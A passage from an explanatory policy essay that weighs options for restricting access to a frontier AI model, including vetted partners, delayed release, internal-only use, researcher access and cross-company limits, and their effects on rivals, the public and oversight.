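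The suspension also left Moonshot much less time to distill Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, as it is accused of doing, than the release dates suggest. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 of those days, three before the suspension and 15 after it. Moonshot would have had to collect its data in those first three days, or collect it in July and finish training within about two weeks. Either is possible, since training on Fable 5's answers might take only a few days.

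### Comparing the alternatives

A developer has more options than selling to everyone or to no one. The table gives the likely effects of five of them.

| Policy | What rivals get | What the public gets | What the leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to vetted partners | Nothing, unless they are partners | Indirect benefits, such as safer software | Some revenue and less distillation |
| Delayed release | The same help, but later | The same model, but later | A temporary head start |
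| Internal use only | Little beyond proof that it is possible | No access and little outside scrutiny | The longest head start, but no sales of that model |
| Vetted access for AI researchers | Little, if the checks work | More independent research | Better outside testing, but some risk of leaks |
| Agreed limits across companies | Less help from every participant | More time to prepare, if the limits also cover internal use | Less fear that rivals will overtake it |

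The partners that Anthropic vetted for Mythos Preview in April 2026 included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all develop AI models. Vetting partners for cybersecurity may therefore do little to keep a model from rival developers. By June, Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety. Wider access helps more defenders, but it also gives rivals more chances to get in through a stolen password or a careless contractor. Restricting access also leaves excluded organisations competing with those that have the model.

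Delayed release treats customers more equally. President Trump signed an order in June that asks developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release, so some delay may become routine. Axios reported that OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 that month only to a small group of approved customers. A delay gives testers time to find problems, and it lengthens the leader's lead a little because the leader continues to use the model internally. It can't do much more. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year, so even a ban would only postpone the problem.

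Keeping a model for internal use only protects best against distillation, but it raises the strongest worries about the developer's power. The public can't test the model, and outside researchers can't use it to check the developer's safety claims. If the developer's staff also use the model to build the next one, outsiders have the least visibility into the most important work in AI.

Vetted access for AI researchers would most directly reduce the harm from restriction. A university group could prove who it is, describe its project, and get Fable 5 without the research classifier. Mowshowitz mentioned a list of approved users as one possible replacement for hidden safeguards. Few universities have enough chips to train a frontier model, so this would give competitors little direct help, though what researchers learn could still reach competitors when they publish or change jobs.

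If Anthropic draws up the list, a scientist who wants to show that Claude is unsafe has to ask Anthropic for permission. Researchers without a well-known employer might also struggle to qualify. A public body or a group of universities could draw up the list instead, and Anthropic could object only on specified security grounds.

Agreements between companies could slow AI development the most, but they are the hardest to arrange. Companies could agree to screen AI research requests, delay releases, or slow their own development. Screening and delays mainly hold back followers, while the leaders keep using their best models. Only a limit on internal development would slow the leaders too. Anthropic has called for the option of a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI has proposed an international organisation that could arrange one when needed, according to Transformer. Such an agreement would need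 the same kind of inspection as Howard's proposal, in every country with a serious competitor.
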